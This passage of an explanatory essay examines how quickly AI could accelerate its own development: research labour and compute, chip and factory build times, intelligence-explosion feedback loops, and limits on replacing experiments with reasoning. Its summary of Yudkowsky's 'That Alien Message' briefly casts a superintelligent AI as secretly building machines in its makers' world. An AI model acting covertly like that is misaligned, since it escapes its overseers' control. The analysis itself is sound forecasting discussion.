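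Doubling the pace of AI progress would take much more than twice the labour, because capabilities grow through larger training runs as well as better algorithms. If training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms must make up the whole difference. For example, if algorithms used to supply half of all progress, they must now improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments, which Cotra treats as about equally important. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour therefore has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times.

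Cotra thinks the present figure may be nearer ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, though this estimate is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. If experiment compute grew in step with labour, as Tadepalli argues, the first part of this calculation would give only two to three times.

The data show that Anthropic found enough compute, whether by buying chips, moving them from other work or planning better experiments, to make progress noticeably faster while using far more AI labour. This is evidence against the prediction that a shortage of compute would cancel out AI's help from the beginning.

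The laboratories' results cannot show whether this will continue with much more labour. In the economists' formula, with equal weights and no extra research compute, making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes about 6 times the labour if p is 0 and about 11 times if p is −0.4. Both values fit what is known about Anthropic, since nobody can measure the increase in labour precisely enough to tell which is right. But with a hundred times the labour, software progress would be 10 times as fast if p is 0 and less than 4 times as fast if p is −0.4.

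Cotra's forecast depends on which of these is closer to the truth. If the acceleration compounds, with each gain in capability speeding up the researchers who produce the next, Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Treating labour and compute as equally important in this simple way amounts to setting p at 0, which means extra labour can raise the pace of progress without limit. Cotra's reasoning includes diminishing returns but not a compute bottleneck that tightens as labour grows.

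The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, also drew strong conclusions from the evidence of acceleration. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of 10 November 2026, all the authors expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately and substantially slowed development. Before the update, even the author who expected it soonest had given only a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive before 2029. The authors put the chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

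The group's forecasting model treats the shortage of experiments differently from Cotra's calculation. In the model, once AI has automated coding, the speed of takeoff depends heavily on how quickly research taste improves. Better taste gets more progress out of the same experiments, and if it improves fast enough, each doubling of the pace of research takes less time than the one before. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their TasteVal result into an August version of the model, the share of simulations with this acceleration rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

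Jaffe and Sherburn call these figures naive extrapolations, not forecasts, because they hold only if the three-month doubling continues and applies to research on a much larger scale. Another year at that rate would raise the multiplier from 2.3 to about 37. An AI researcher would then need about 65 minutes of computing to match what the best experts achieved in 40 hours, which would leave time for far fewer experiments. If a result still has to be tested at least once, the savings must eventually stop, but the benchmark has not yet reached that point.

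## How fast could machines build more chips, power and factories?

A laboratory that has put all the chips it can spare into research has to buy more computing power, and someone has to build it. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed to spend more than $3 trillion on data centres, equipment and energy, according to Bloomberg's count, reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Future leases, some of them for 30 years, account for about $1.3 trillion of this, and some of the rest is unrelated to data centres. Morgan Stanley used a different method for seven companies and also arrived at about $3 trillion, according to *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (Axios, 2026).

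More spending does not always get capacity built on time. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Yet Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for the year by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because other companies delivered capacity late.

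### What lies under a data centre

An AI data centre is a building full of specialised chips and the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies such as Nvidia and Google design the chips but leave most of the manufacturing to others. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced processors. TSMC's lithography machines use light to project the design onto discs of silicon called wafers. Other machines etch the pattern and add layers, and the process repeats until each wafer holds many finished processors. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines that use it.

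AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor very quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory. TSMC then joins it to the processor on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packages it about 8 weeks before. So even with a finished design and a free place in the factory, a new AI chip takes about four months to make.

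SemiWiki quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that a new chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that developing a new generation of chip technology, building the capacity for it and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. TSMC expects its next generation, due in 2028, to be 10 to 15 per cent faster than its current best at the same power.

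A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city, so it may need new power stations and a new connection to the grid. American power projects completed in 2023 had typically taken about five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation. Developers can sometimes avoid this wait. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI moved into an empty factory in Memphis, relied largely on mobile gas turbines, and had 100,000 chips running in about four months. But xAI could buy those chips and turbines from existing factories.

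Robot factories are easier to build than chip factories. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that, with unlimited money, building a robot factory would take six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries.

| What someone has to make | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| An AI chip of an existing design, in an existing factory | about 4 months |
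| A robot factory in China | 6 to 9 months |
| A robot factory in most Western countries | 2 years or more |
| A chip factory | 2 to 3 years, plus 1 to 2 to reach full production |
| A new generation of chip technology, from development to high volume | 5 to 7 years |

### The scarcest component keeps changing

In late 2024 and early 2025, the scarcest component was packaging, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC responded by expanding its packaging capacity from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to roughly 70,000 two years later.

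Memory then became the bottleneck. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to continue through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the lithography machines in them.

Advanced processors were easier to obtain. The same four companies used only about 12 per cent of the world's advanced wafers in 2025, while most went into phones, personal computers and other products. AI companies could therefore get more by outbidding phone makers, without waiting for a new factory. If AI chips took every advanced wafer, their share would rise about eightfold, but after that their production could grow only as fast as factory capacity.

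The spare capacity is already shrinking. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* describes processors and memory as the main constraint on new AI computing, ahead of packaging and data-centre power. S&P Global (2026) reports that TSMC's factories ran at 96.6 per cent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. TSMC is adding three factories for its 3-nanometre process, which Nvidia's next AI chips will use. According to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, they will start in the first half of 2027 in Taiwan, the second half of 2027 in Arizona and 2028 in Japan. It forecasts that supply will remain tight for about three years.

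TSMC also raised its investment budget for 2026 to between $60 billion and $64 billion, from about $41 billion the year before. It said it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion because it plans with its equipment suppliers well in advance. If that is right, TSMC can get the money and machines it needs, but it still cannot get the factories sooner. A chip factory that reaches full production in 2029 has to be under construction by 2026. An AI system that became brilliant in 2028 would therefore have to rely for some time on factories that people had already decided to build.

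TSMC has quicker ways to raise output. It is converting machines from its older 5-nanometre process to the 3-nanometre one, shifting work between factories and getting more wafers from each machine. AI could help with all of these, but a factory already running at 96.6 per cent of capacity has little idle time left.

### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, describes three ways AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms and training data. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so the same factories produce better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories, and do the mining and transport those factories depend on.

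| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a leading model | 50% | a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | many months to adapt factories and make a stock of new chips | 65% | a millionfold |
| Chip production | years to build chip factories | 80% | 100,000-fold |

The last column shows how far each loop could raise effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips. The percentages are for each loop alone and assume that regulation, conflict and other human obstacles do not get in the way. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call all these numbers very rough. They put the chance of acceleration at 75 per cent for the first two loops together and 90 per cent for all three.

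They expect the loops to start in the order shown. Software comes first because AI companies can observe their own programmers and produce the data needed to automate them, and because software pays back soonest. Chip research comes next. It also happens largely on computers, but much of the expertise passes from master to apprentice inside other companies, and researchers have to test ideas on physical equipment. Chip production comes last because it involves a huge variety of physical work, and robotics has improved relatively slowly.

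Chip production has the longest delay but the best chance of accelerating. Twice as many robots can build about twice as many new robots without any new ideas, whereas software researchers eventually use up the easy ideas. Robot growth therefore stays exponential, and any improvement in the robots makes it accelerate. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, also discuss why physical industry is a better candidate than software for recursive self-improvement.

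Physics limits how much chips can improve and how many can be made. Forethought estimates that chips similar to today's could become about a hundred times better. A millionfold gain would bring chips close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy an ordinary computer needs to erase one bit of information. Chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, and a further billionfold using all the energy the Sun gives off, if people could capture it.

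The delay of "many months" for chip technology and TSMC's five to seven years refer to different things. A factory can often start making a new Nvidia design without delay, but a better lithography machine has to be built and installed before it can be used. If TSMC's schedule includes two to three years of construction and one to two years of increasing production, a new factory would still take three to five years even if an AI system finished the research instantly. Converting an old factory could take less time.

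Forethought outlines three ways the loops might combine:

- In the gradual scenario, software and chip technology are not enough to make progress accelerate. Growth starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up as industry expands.
- In the bumpy scenario, better software raises effective compute about a thousandfold very quickly. Progress then slows until hardware catches up.
- In the rapid scenario, the software surge is at least a millionfold, and the resulting AI systems find ways to shorten the hardware delays before the surge ends.

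The difference between the last two depends largely on how much construction time intelligence can remove.

### Factories that build factories

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) look more closely at how physical industry could expand itself. They expect this to happen in three stages.

People still do the physical work in the first stage, but AI directs them. Workers might carry phones that let an AI system watch and advise them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double each worker's productivity and that better management could triple firms' output. If office workers who lost their jobs to AI also moved into manual work and doubled that workforce, physical output would rise about tenfold.

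This estimate may be too low or too high. A reader of the LessWrong version of *The Industrial Explosion* repeats an objection from David Manheim, who thinks the best workers may be many times better than average, in which case good instructions could achieve more. But producing ten times as much generally requires more machines and materials as well as better work. Better coaching would not make a chip factory already running near capacity produce ten times as many chips.

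In the second stage, robots replace the workers. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, so capable robots should follow soon after capable AI. Factories would make parts for machines, which would make parts for other machines, until together they could reproduce the whole network, so no single robot would have to copy itself. The third stage would use machines small enough to build things atom by atom.

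Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of how quickly the robot factories could double in number. The first uses American manufacturing, which in 2022 had about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment and added $2.6 trillion to the value of its materials. If that output were all new buildings and equipment, manufacturing could double its capital in about two years. They expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh labour costs, and AI management to shorten the time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

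The other estimate is based on a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and works as well as a good human worker. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three shifts at twice the average productivity would do $240,000 worth of work a year, enough to pay for itself in five months. But the price of a robot covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, since a factory normally pays for itself over many years. An industry that doubled every few months would have to pay for new factories almost at once, and build them in weeks. Allowing for this raises the estimated doubling time to one or two years, and cheap AI labour lowers it to about one year.

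The note's final estimate of the doubling time is roughly a year in the main text and a few years in the appendix. The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years. The appendix's estimate seems safer, because the $5.4 trillion figure for American manufacturing excludes the mines, power stations, ports and roads that manufacturers rely on. A self-expanding industry would have to double those too.

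### What a construction delay does to growth

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a stock of factories and machines produces twice its own cost in new factories and machines every year. If each new factory could start work immediately, the stock would grow continuously at a rate of g = 2 per year and double in about four months (ln 2 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.35 years).

Now suppose that each factory takes L years to build. The factories that open today are the work of the industry as it was L years ago, when it was smaller by a factor of e^(gL). The growth rate therefore has to satisfy

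g = 2e^(−gL)

With a one-year delay, g is about 0.85 and the stock doubles in about ten months. The stock can double in less time than it takes to build a factory because new projects start continuously and many are under construction at once.

The last column of the table shows what happens if the factories become ten times as productive.

| Construction time | Doubling time if capital yields twice its cost each year | Doubling time if it yields 20 times its cost |
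|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 months | 13 days |
| 6 months | 7.3 months | 2.4 months |
| 1 year | 9.8 months | 3.8 months |
| 3 years | 17 months | 8.3 months |
| 5 years | 24 months | 12 months |

If machines could be built instantly, a tenfold rise in their productivity would make growth ten times as fast. If they take a year to build, the same rise makes growth only about 2.6 times as fast, and if they take five years, about twice as fast. As machines become more productive, their growth depends more on how long they take to build.

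Davidson and Hadshar argue that an industrial explosion would accelerate. Companies usually make things more cheaply as they gain experience, and studies of various industries suggest that the number of robots would double one to five times before their cost halved. Davidson and Hadshar assume that halving the cost would double the growth rate. If the first doubling took a year and the cost halved every three doublings, the tenth doubling would take about six weeks, and all ten would take less than four and a half years.

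But the studies measure cost, and a cheaper factory may take just as long to build. In the example with a one-year delay, halving the cost shortens the doubling time from 9.8 to 6.9 months, whereas Davidson and Hadshar's rule would give 4.9. Growth would accelerate as quickly as their rule predicts only if construction times fell as fast as costs. Davidson and Hadshar recognise a related problem, that one kind of equipment could hold back everything else if its cost fell more slowly, and chip factories are an obvious candidate.

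Davidson and Hadshar use animal populations to estimate how fast machines might eventually multiply. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so they take a doubling time of days or weeks as the upper bound on speed. A reader on LessWrong questions this bound because evolution may not have found the fastest possible design. The bound could instead be too high, because flies and rats multiply this fast only when they have plenty of ready-made food, while machines would have to mine and refine their materials.

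### How fast could people build robots?

Denain and Rivière examine what companies could do with human engineers and workers, without robots that build robots. They estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but that trend may not last because it started from such a small base.

The part of a humanoid robot most likely to run short is the reducer, a set of precise gears that slows a motor so that it can move a heavy limb. Current world supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if other industries used none. New suppliers could increase the supply fairly quickly, because reducers need micrometre precision, whereas advanced chips need nanometre precision and extremely clean factories.

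If humanoids suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think companies could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Even ten million robots working three shifts would do the work of only about 30 million people, and the world has more than three billion workers. An industrial explosion would therefore still depend mainly on human labour in its first few years.

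Wars show how quickly people can increase production when they have to. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it. The mobilisation rate, a doubling about every eight months, is faster than Davidson and Hadshar's starting estimate for robots. But much of the increase in military production came from converting existing car factories. Synthetic rubber production, which started from almost nothing, took four years to build up even with huge government spending.

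### Which delays could intelligence shorten?

Tesla's Shanghai factory began trial production eight months after breaking ground, while similar projects outside China typically take two years or more. Concrete sets as fast in China as elsewhere, so most of the extra time must come from permits, organisation and the availability of workers and parts. In the illustration where capital yields twice its cost each year, cutting construction from two years to nine months would shorten the doubling time from about fourteen months to nine.

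An AI system could reduce several of these delays. It could design a factory in days, predict months in advance that a crucial part would arrive late, and divide a building into sections that separate crews could build at the same time. It could also prepare a permit application quickly, but officials would still have to approve it unless governments changed the rules.

Better scheduling could also reduce the time wafers wait between machines, but only to a point, because queues grow rapidly as machines approach full use. A factory that keeps every machine busy produces more chips, but each chip takes longer to make. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, raising a machine's use from 90 to 96 per cent makes the average wait more than two and a half times as long.

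Some processes take a fixed time however well people plan. Builders usually judge the strength of concrete after 28 days. Ships need weeks to carry heavy equipment across an ocean. Chip makers often run sample chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to check that they will last for years. An intelligent planner can choose faster-setting concrete, send urgent parts by air and do other work while a test is running. These choices can keep a slow process from delaying the whole project, but they do not shorten the test itself.

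A chip factory takes one to two years to reach full production, and that time includes both kinds of delay. Engineers spend much of it finding out why chips fail, adjusting the machines and trying again. A better engineer might solve the problems in fewer attempts, but each new batch of wafers still takes weeks to go through the factory.

### Ore, energy and heat

Davidson and Hadshar doubt that raw materials would stop an industrial explosion. They point out that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people have used materials more efficiently, found substitutes or improved their mines. They also note that the human body is largely carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, so a capable physical worker does not have to contain rare metals.

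The economy has historically grown by a few per cent a year, which gave people decades to find substitutes for scarce materials. A new mine commonly takes more than ten years to go from discovery to production. If industry doubled every year, it would need about a thousand times as much material after ten years, unless it used much less for each machine. The supply of ore could therefore slow growth for a time, even if there were enough in the ground. Robots made mostly of carbon might avoid the problem, but nobody knows how to build them yet.

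Davidson and Hadshar think energy would set the final limit on Earth. Five per cent of the sunlight that reaches the planet could power 100 trillion robots as efficient as the human body, which uses about 100 watts. That would be more than 10,000 robots for every person alive. Together they would use roughly 500 times as much energy as the world does now, or about nine doublings.

Heat would become a problem sooner if the energy came from nuclear fission or fusion, because these release heat the planet would not otherwise receive. Using sixty times as much energy as the world does today, all from such sources, would add about 2.4 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, nearly as much as the net warming effect people have had on the climate so far. An industry that doubled its energy use every year would reach that level in about six years.

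## Can reasoning replace experiments?

Laboratories, telescopes and particle colliders take years to build, and they exist mainly to answer questions. A good enough mind might answer some of those questions from existing data, and so wait for fewer instruments. Yudkowsky set out this idea in a short story.

### The alien message

Yudkowsky (2008), in *That Alien Message*, imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand has Einstein's potential. One night, stars all over the sky begin to change brightness, one every second. Each becomes either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, and the changes are evenly spaced only for observers on Earth. Most people take the pattern for a message in two symbols, and scientists set out to read it:

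1. The symbols fall into groups of 32, and after 512 groups the pattern starts again with small changes, like the next row of a picture. The stars stop after about seven weeks, having sent 256 rows.
2. Scientists study the picture for years. One theory is that it shows objects in a space with five dimensions, and another is that it shows a simple computer program at work. As a check, gifted students see only the first 32 rows and try to predict the other 224.
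3. A second picture begins ten years after the first. Within 128 symbols, it is clear that objects in the five-dimensional space have moved slightly and that the computer-program theory does not fit.
4. The third picture shows how the movements are changing, and the scientists have to revise their physics. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

The pictures are frames of a video from slow, rather dim aliens, who are running the humans' universe as a simulation on their computer. The humans get access to the aliens' internet, learn their science and secretly start building machines in the aliens' world. This takes the humans half a billion years, but only three days pass for the aliens. The humans stand for an AI system that thinks much better and faster than its makers.

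Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its favourite hypothesis.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a given amount of data. On average, one extra bit (the answer to a yes-or-no question) can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. But this limit still allows a lot to be learned from little data, since twenty ideal bits can single out one possibility in a million, and the first picture in the story contains more than four million bits. Data can only distinguish between possibilities that predict different data, however. As Yudkowsky says, a bit that is uncorrelated with a quantity carries no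 information about it.

Even the humans in the story rely on experiments as well as reasoning. They read the aliens' physics papers, learn more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens did, and use the aliens' laboratories to make proteins. Their whole civilisation also spends ten years thinking about each frame. An AI system would need a great deal of computing power to do as much thinking, so it might need fewer laboratories only by using more chips.

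### What a webcam cannot detect

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied to the story in 2023. In Newton's theory, all masses attract one another, so two falling apples should also pull each other together. The force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is under three trillionths of a newton, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. In ten seconds, it would move each apple about a nanometre towards the other. (titotal's figure is a tenth of this, apparently because of an error in dividing the force by the mass.)

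A webcam would therefore show two apples falling side by side, with no sign that they attract each other. To reach Newton's theory, the AI would have to suppose that an object roughly 10²⁵ times as heavy as an apple lay out of view. Simpler explanations would be that the ground pulls on everything or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

In the 1790s, Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between small objects with purpose-built equipment, including a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. The effects of general relativity are even harder to detect, because its predictions differ from Newton's by tiny amounts in cases such as the orbit of Mercury and the path of starlight near the Sun.

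titotal also illustrates the essay with pictures of an apple and some grass, and later reveals that both are computer graphics. The software that made them contains neither theory of gravity. A mind that confidently deduced general relativity from these pictures would be wrong about the world they came from.

The two writers disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky says the AI would have general relativity among its hypotheses, which is plausible because the equations are short and a search through simple theories could reach them early. titotal denies that the AI would have good reason to believe the theory. An engineer has to know which theory is true, and that still requires the right measurement. But a mind with a good list of theories can work out which measurement would distinguish them, and titotal agrees that an AI could have discovered the laws of physics from the same experiments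 much faster than people did.

### Thinkism

In *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence alone cannot solve problems. He criticises a scenario in which a new superintelligence takes only hours to work out how proteins fold, orders some by post and has a working nanomachine a few days later. He thinks this confuses intelligence with work. Nobody can discover how cells age by reading all the existing papers and thinking hard, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, however clever the experimenter is. Kelly thinks that even physicists a thousand times as clever as today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

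Reasoning can produce a correct prediction without being able to confirm it. In 1964, Peter Higgs and other physicists predicted a new particle by working on the mathematics of existing theories. Physicists confirmed that it existed only in 2012, 48 years later, using a collider 27 kilometres around.

Kelly's protein example also supports the opposing view more than he expected. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. It needed no new experiments, but it had learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over several decades. Reasoning can replace further experiments when people have already done enough similar ones.

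In *The Thinkism Fallacy* (The Technium), Kelly adds that persistence sometimes succeeds where intelligence fails, because researchers keep trying until an experiment works. The need for persistence is less of an obstacle for AI, since a company can run an agent for as long as it is willing to pay.

Bryan Caplan made a broader objection on Econlib in 2013. He wrote that observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination, and that clever people, including those who study intelligence for a living, do not seem to make themselves any cleverer. He also argued that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. Commenters replied that people cannot edit their own brains as an AI system can edit its software, and that a process could level off far above human ability. Caplan said he would believe in superintelligence when he saw it. Since then, METR has observed AI speeding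 up its own development, though not the runaway growth that Caplan doubted.

One commenter asked whether Caplan would also have waited to see the first atomic bomb. The bomb's history shows when people can rely on theory. The designers of the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima never tested a complete one, because its mechanism was simple and they had already measured the relevant properties of uranium. The plutonium bomb was more complicated, so they tested it in the New Mexico desert first.

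### When the equations are known but too costly to solve

An AI system can learn the known laws of physics by reading, but it may still be unable to calculate what they imply. For instance, engineers designing transistors, solar cells and LED lights need to know a material's band gap, which is the energy an electron needs before it can move freely and carry a current. Physicists have known the governing equation since 1926, yet they cannot solve it exactly for most materials.

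The difficulty is that electrons repel one another, so nobody can treat them one at a time. Suppose that a physicist divides space into a grid with ten points in each of its three directions. Describing one electron takes 10³, or 1,000, numbers, one for each point. Describing two takes a million, because each position of the first electron has to be combined with each position of the second. In general,

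numbers needed for N electrons = 10^(3N)

One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Storing the electrons' joint wavefunction on a grid with ten points along each axis would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Many of these numbers are redundant because electrons are interchangeable, but removing the duplicates still leaves more numbers than there are atoms in the Earth. A computer with a thousand times as much memory could handle only one or two more electrons.

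Physicists therefore use approximations. The computing time for a fast one grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, and for a more accurate one with the fourth power. If the fast method takes one minute for 100 electrons, and the two methods otherwise have the same overheads, the times are as follows.

| Electrons | Cheap approximation | More accurate approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
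| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

The method that needs less computing can get a band gap wrong by a factor of two. In tests from 2006, a version of the more accurate method still got band gaps wrong by about 8 per cent for diamond and about 11 per cent for zinc oxide.

These figures describe the methods people have found so far, and an AI system might find better ones. Computer scientists have good theoretical reasons to doubt that any method is efficient for every material, but a chip designer needs only one that works for useful materials. The amount of computation required is therefore a strong reason to doubt that an AI system could replace experiments by calculating everything from first principles, but a weaker one if the system looks for good shortcuts.

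Better methods would not supply missing facts about a particular object. The properties of a lump of silicon depend on its impurities, and someone has to measure those. Researchers often save hundreds of experiments by using a rough simulation to reject most of a long list of candidate materials, but they still make and test the few that remain.

### Mathematics and biology in 2026

Mathematics may not require waiting for experiments. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous questions about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science ("Why would you ruin your career?", September 2026). If they all worked the whole time, a single agent would need about a century to do the same amount of work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of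 Buckmaster's unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

The agents could work so fast because a computer can check a proof line by line, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. They proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. But the proof is about the equations, which don't represent the molecules that make up real water, so only measurements can show how water behaves under extreme conditions.

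Biologists have no such checker. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described small proteins that a general-purpose model had designed, using reasoning and code, to stick to a chosen target, as many drugs do. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 bound to their targets, or 10.9 per cent. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, had reported a success rate of 19 per cent.

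The model did much better when it started from proteins already known to work. It redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small relatives of antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70 per cent) bound. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the contrast fits the history of AlphaFold, which predicted well because biologists had already measured many similar proteins.

Even the model's own designers could not have found the successful designs from computer scores. OpenAI wrote of an earlier protein model that computer-only tests are often of limited value because it is unclear whether better scores mean more useful proteins. Results also vary between targets. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports success rates above 20 per cent across 15 targets, but rates for individual targets ranged from zero to 90 per cent.

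Better reasoning reduces the number of tests needed. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that 40 per cent of Claude Mythos Preview's designs for one protein worked, compared with 3.7 per cent of people's entries in an earlier competition. If each design succeeds or fails independently, a researcher needs to test 80 designs at the human rate to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, but only 6 at Claude's rate. Testing fewer designs saves money, but it does not cut the time in proportion, because a laboratory can test 80 designs side by side. The wait becomes much shorter only if better designs reduce the number of successive rounds of testing, each of which depends on the results of the last.

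A discovery by Anthropic's agents shows how far AI can get ahead of laboratory work. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a search of DNA data for relatives of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The search took about 950 agents 21 hours, according to CNN's report in October. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that the agents found 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them down to 20. In one of them, an agent noticed repeated stretches of DNA similar to those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

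Constantin (2026) notes in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that nobody knew what the enzyme system did when Anthropic announced it. Its function was still unknown in October. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, and The Irish Times (2026), in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, report a dispute over credit. A University of Copenhagen researcher said the finding matched unpublished work his team had shared with Claude.

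CRISPR itself took much longer to understand. Biologists noticed its repeats in 1987. In 2005 several groups compared DNA sequences on computers, found that the stretches between the repeats matched viral DNA, and suggested that bacteria used them for defence. An experiment confirmed this in 2007. AI agents working nonstop might have made the comparison sooner, but they too would have had to wait for biologists to sequence enough viruses. Anthropic says it had to build its own laboratory for its new way of doing biology.

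### What automated laboratories change

Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) explains that AI has advanced more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because biology depends on laboratory work. Robots can do some of that work day and night. In 2023 A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, spent 17 days trying to make 58 materials that computers had predicted, and its developers reported making 41 of them. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that none of the materials was new. The robots had produced results faster than the software could reliably interpret them.

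Robots can also make experiments cheaper and more numerous. In early 2026, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside living cells, and the model used the results to choose which mixtures to test next. This process cut the cost of making a protein by about 40 per cent.

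How much AI and robots can speed up an experiment depends on which steps take the time. Suppose one round takes ten days: three for planning and analysis, three waiting for a free technician, and four for cells to grow. An AI system that plans and analyzes instantly, with robots that are always available, would shorten the round to four days, making research two and a half times as fast. They could also test a thousand samples at once instead of ten, but the cells would still need four days to grow.

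AI has already shortened data analysis. eWeek describes a trial in which Claude Opus 5 interpreted raw data from two kinds of chemical instrument in 23 and 19 minutes. Testing medicines on people remains slow. Anthropic has a drug-discovery programme, but R&D World reports that the company did not say what it would do with promising candidates, which a drug company would normally take into clinical trials.

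### Experiments that run on computers

AI research has some of the advantages of mathematics, because its experiments run on computers and don't require growing cells. TasteVal showed that AI models can already save computing power by choosing experiments well.

A result from a small AI model may not hold for a large one, unlike a mathematical proof, which stays correct if it was correct to begin with. Nobody has a theory that reliably predicts everything a new model will be able to do, so researchers have to train large models to find out, much as physicists use colliders to learn what theory can't tell them. However, AI companies build far more data centres than physicists build colliders.

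A laboratory full of AI researchers could therefore improve quickly at anything it can measure on its own computers. It is less clear that this would make its models good at everything else.

### Does general ability need practice in the real world?

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating AI research will not quickly produce an AI system that is superhuman in every field, because an isolated laboratory would improve its models' scores on its own tests while their usefulness outside the laboratory lagged behind. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

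Reed observes that AI models become good at what they practise. Programming is easy to practise because code is text, and the internet holds enormous amounts of it. For most other work, the internet holds descriptions and advice, but no record of someone doing the job step by step. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Claude, for instance, can write well about strategy in the card game Dominion but is not very good at playing it.

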